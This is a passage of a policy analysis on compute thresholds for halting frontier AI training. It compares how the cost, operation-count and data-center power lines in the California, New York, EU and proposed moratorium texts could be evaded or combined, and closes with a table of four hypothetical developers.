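The cloud-price rule was generous but not very clear. California's wording, given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), let the developer calculate the cost as long as the calculation was reasonable. Neither state specified whether "cloud compute" meant the chips the developer had used or the market in general. At late-2026 prices, 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic cost up to $124 million on H100s but $85–90 million on B200s, so a developer with H100s could argue for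 the B200 price. A chip that its designer never rents out has no market price.

Both states also used the price at the start of training. When B200 rental prices doubled in the spring of 2026, a $100 million line would have allowed 2.8×10^26 operations for a run that began in early March and 1.3×10^26 for one that began six weeks later. A regulator could settle most of these disputes by publishing monthly prices for each type of chip, though it would still have to decide when a run had begun.

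New York's legislators also narrowed which computing the developer had to price. In an early print of the bill, the New York State Senate counted the computing "used in training a model". The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted only the "final training run", which it didn't define. That left out experiments and perhaps earlier stages of training. Suppose a developer spends $90 million training a model, saves it, and spends another $90 million on a new run that starts from the saved copy. The developer could claim the final run cost $90 million. A court might treat the two as one run, but a clause that adds up every stage would be safer.

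Splitting the work among subsidiaries would probably have failed. Both states defined a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert", so sister companies working on one model would count as one person. SB 1047 also required courts to disregard corporate formalities, but only to make affiliates share liability, and only if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably. An early print of New York's bill had a similar clause, but the final version did not.

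Training split between unrelated companies is harder to regulate, and New York's current law has this gap even though it no longer uses cost. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and releases it publicly for download, then another company trains it further with the same amount. The finished model has used 1.8×10^26 operations, but the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass 10^26. Neither company has done so, and if they have never communicated, they are probably not acting in concert.

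### Operations: what belongs in the total?

The EU's remedy is to count compute cumulatively. Under recital 111 of the AI Act, training compute includes the computing used for everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission (2025) states in its guidelines on general-purpose models that providers should generally count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. They must also count every operation equally, so they can't discount 8-bit arithmetic.

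| Computing | Does it count in the EU? | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before deployment | Yes | Improvements after deployment |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Data that the developer makes public |
| Training older models whose parameters the new one reuses or merges | Yes | The provider may have to guess what another company used |
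| Training the larger model in a distillation | No | A small model can inherit much of a large one's ability |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No | Developers may shift work to these models |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Better methods found this way |

If the second company in the New York example sold its model in Europe, it would have to include the first company's computing operations in its count. A developer must also count the computing used for samples it discards, so if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100.

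The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public data. This is reasonable for data posted by others, but it also lets a developer lower its total by publishing synthetic data it generated itself. A better rule would exclude only data that someone else generated.

Providers can choose how to estimate their compute, as long as they expect the true number to be within 30% of the figure they report. A developer could therefore report 9×10^24 operations in good faith when the true number was 1.17×10^25, above the EU's line of 10^25. That tolerance does little harm when crossing the line only requires a notification. If crossing it triggered a halt, a regulator could apply the line to the top of the range, so any estimate above 7.7×10^24 would count as crossing.

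Cumulative counting also includes the heavy reinforcement learning used to train models like Grok 4, which a count of pre-training alone would miss.

Distillation needs its own clause, because the EU counts the operations that produce a larger model's private outputs but not those that trained the larger model. New York's 2025 text covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million. The definition had three gaps:

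- The larger model had to qualify through its own training, so a model distilled from another distilled model was outside the definition.
- The new model had to be smaller than the one it learned from.
- The definition covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. It did not cover reinforcement learning in which a larger model scores the answers.

DLA Piper (2025) noted that California's SB 53 never had a distillation clause, and New York dropped its own to match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

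Distillation needs a capable model to learn from, so it mostly spreads abilities that already exist. That makes it a modest gap if the halt is meant to prevent models more capable than today's, but a serious one if the aim is to limit how many groups have dangerous models.

The EU's count stops at deployment, so it leaves out inference compute. New York's 2025 text partly addressed this by requiring developers to test whether running a model with more compute would make it more dangerous, but only for models already above the line.

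### Power: can one model train at several sites?

A limit on each site's power does little if a developer can link several sites. Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centers connected by its own network. This shows that large-scale training across sites is possible, but not that every developer could do it or that any set of buildings would work. Bloomberg reported that Colossus 1 was too mixed to serve in a larger training cluster, which suggests that the equipment has to be fairly uniform.

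Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread out than pre-training. The chips that generate answers don't need to exchange results at every step, so they can be far from the chips that update the model.

Splitting a training run across sites can increase the total computation even if coordination wastes much of the capacity. A 20 MW site with GB200s can perform 1.3×10^26 operations in 100 days. Three 19 MW sites could perform 3.6×10^26 in the same time if they worked together perfectly, or 1.8×10^26 if coordination wasted half of their capacity. Three sites outperform one as long as they keep more than about a third of their normal efficiency. A single-site power limit therefore restricts training much less than it appears to, unless long-distance training is extremely inefficient.

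The Moratorium Act's remedy is to combine "connected" sites under common control. SB 1047 instead defined a computing cluster as machines linked, directly or through one another, by "data center networking" faster than 100 gigabits per second. Unlike President Biden's earlier executive order, it did not require the machines to be in a single data center, so it could have covered two buildings with a fast link between them. An operator might have argued, though, that a long-distance line was not data center networking.

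Neither approach deals well with rented capacity. A developer could rent three sites from unrelated landlords, with each site below the power limit, and no owner or operator would control all three. SB 1047 was meant to reach renters by requiring cloud companies to record each large customer's identity and source of payment. It also required them to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly, which would be useful in a halt.

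But each supplier would have known only about its own sales. If a developer bought 4×10^25 operations from each of three companies, its total would have passed 10^26, though no single company would have sold it that much. The attorney general could have requested the records that operators had to keep, but would first have needed a reason to compare them. A better rule would require suppliers to report large customers to one office, which could add up each customer's purchases.

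A developer can stay under a power limit by training more slowly for longer, but that doesn't reduce the number of operations. New York's current definition applies as soon as a developer begins a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, however slowly it trains. The developer could still plan a smaller run and extend it later, so a regulator would need updated operation totals as well as the original plan.

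The simplest way around a construction freeze is to move existing computing from other work to training, which the Moratorium Act's ban on upgrades doesn't prevent.

### What changes when a law combines the lines?

Under an AND test, a developer is covered only if it crosses every line. It can escape by staying under whichever line is easiest to avoid, so adding a condition can only weaken the rule. An OR test covers anyone who crosses at least one line, so it is harder to avoid but catches more harmless work.

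Suppose a cost test and a power test each miss 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Test | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either measure alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both lines (AND) | 36% | 1% |
| At least one line (OR) | 4% | 19% |

In practice the errors would not be independent. New chips and many better methods lower both the cost and the power of a run, so the same dangerous runs would often fall under both lines. The OR test would then miss more than 4%.

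The choice between an AND test and an OR test also matters as computing gets cheaper. Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations today, and computing per dollar improves by 49% a year. Under an AND test with a dollar line indexed to inflation, a developer could perform 7.3×10^26 operations after five years without being covered. Under an OR test, it would still be covered at 10^26, because it would reach the operation line before the dollar line. When SB 1047 moved from OR to AND, it tied its definition to the weaker of the two lines.

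The dollar line would still have some effect in the OR test because it would cover expensive runs with low operation counts, such as those that spend much of their budget on reinforcement learning at low utilization. It would also catch developers who were merely inefficient, and a sudden rise in rents could push runs over the line that had been legal when their developers planned them.

An AND test makes sense when the legislature mainly wants to spare small companies, as California did. If the purpose is to stop dangerous training, missing one dangerous run may be much worse than delaying several harmless ones, which favors an OR test. But an OR test that included a 20 MW power threshold would halt much ordinary business. The 19% in the example could mean hospitals and banks losing their cloud services.

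### Can a visible measure trigger a more exact one?

A staged test avoids closing a site on weak evidence. The regulator first checks something it can see, such as a building's power capacity. If that crosses the line, inspectors use the developer's records to count operations, and the regulator can stop the training only on the basis of that count.

Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create. For AI, Heim and Koessler proposed selecting models by operation count and then using capability tests to decide what their developers must do.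 A threshold for data-center power could be applied before both of these steps.

The first line can be low, because a harmless site that crosses it only has to accept an inspection. To cover every site that could perform 10^26 operations within a year, the line would have to be about 4 MW for GB200s and 2 MW for Rubin chips. Satellite analysts already have trouble finding 20 MW sites, so a regulator would need building permits, utility records or a registration rule to find the smaller ones.

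Inspectors would also have to act quickly. At 40% utilization, a 100 MW site with GB200s reaches 10^26 operations in 16 days, so a monthly visit could come too late. A regulator could pause the training while inspectors checked the records. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on an operation count if developers can drop the measures once they prove unnecessary, but a building's power alone would be weaker evidence for a pause.

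A staged test has the same weakness as an AND test. The halt applies only if a site crosses the first line and its training crosses the second, so a developer that avoids the first line never has its operations counted. Giving inspectors several reasons to open a case would remedy this. The U.S. Senate text of the Moratorium Act would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and inspect sites. Cloud companies could report large customers, and developers could be required to declare their plans.

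Employees can also provide information about a model, whether or not it crosses a threshold. SB 1047 would have protected workers who told the state about a dangerous model even if the model was too small or cheap for the bill to cover, according to AGORA's copy of the bill. SB 53 also protects employees who report problems, but New York's law doesn't, as Morrison Foerster noted.

### Four invented developers

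Suppose a halt is meant to stop anyone from training a model as capable as today's ordinary methods can produce with more than 10^26 operations. It could use an operation line of 10^26, a cost line of $100 million or a power line of 20 MW per site. Consider four developers:

- **Three-site developer.** It trains one model for 200 days on GB200s at three 18 MW sites. Even if coordination wastes a fifth of the computing, it performs 5.5×10^26 operations. At a B200 rent of $5.50 an hour, the run costs about $525 million.
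- **Startup.** It rents 1,000 H100s for 60 days in a cloud company's 60 MW building. It performs 4.1×10^24 operations for about $4 million, using ordinary methods.
- **Efficient laboratory.** It trains with 10^25 operations at its own 5 MW site, which takes about a month and costs around $9 million. Its methods are 20 times as efficient as ordinary ones, so its model matches one trained with 2×10^26 operations.
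- **Service site.** It uses 300 MW to answer users' questions and trains nothing.

The halt should stop the three-site developer and the efficient laboratory, but not the other two. The table assumes that the regulator has accurate figures.

| Test | Three-site developer | Startup | Efficient laboratory | Service site | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed (error) | Allowed | 1 |
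| Over $100 million | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed (error) | Allowed | 1 |
| Over 20 MW at one site | Allowed (error) | Stopped with its landlord (error) | Allowed (error) | Stopped (error) | 4 |
| All three lines (AND) | Allowed (error) | Allowed | Allowed (error) | Allowed | 2 |
| Any of the three (OR) | Stopped | Stopped with its landlord (error) | Allowed (error) | Stopped (error) | 3 |
| Power first, then operations | Allowed (error) | Allowed after inspection | Allowed (error) | Allowed after inspection | 2 |
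| The same, with connected sites combined | Stopped | Allowed after inspection | Allowed (error) | Allowed after inspection | 1 |

Used alone, the power threshold gives the wrong result in all four cases, though these were chosen to expose its weaknesses and don't show how often it would fail. It does much better as the first stage of an inspection, provided the law counts the three sites as one 54 MW site.

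Even then, the staged test only matches a plain operation count. It does better when the regulator's figures are incomplete. If the three-site developer owned its chips and reported nothing, a regulator relying on reported operations would miss it, and one relying on cloud records would know nothing about its costs. An investigator could still find the permits and grid connections for its three 18 MW buildings.

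None of the tests stops the efficient laboratory. Lowering the operation line to 5×10^24 would stop it and still spare the startup, but only temporarily. If methods became 2.7 times as efficient over the next year, the laboratory could produce the same model with 3.7×10^24 operations, fewer than the startup uses today. Distinguishing the laboratory from the startup would then require evidence of what each model could do. SB 1047's original performance test, which used a fixed comparison to a 2024 model, would have applied to the laboratory only if it could reasonably have expected its model to perform that well.
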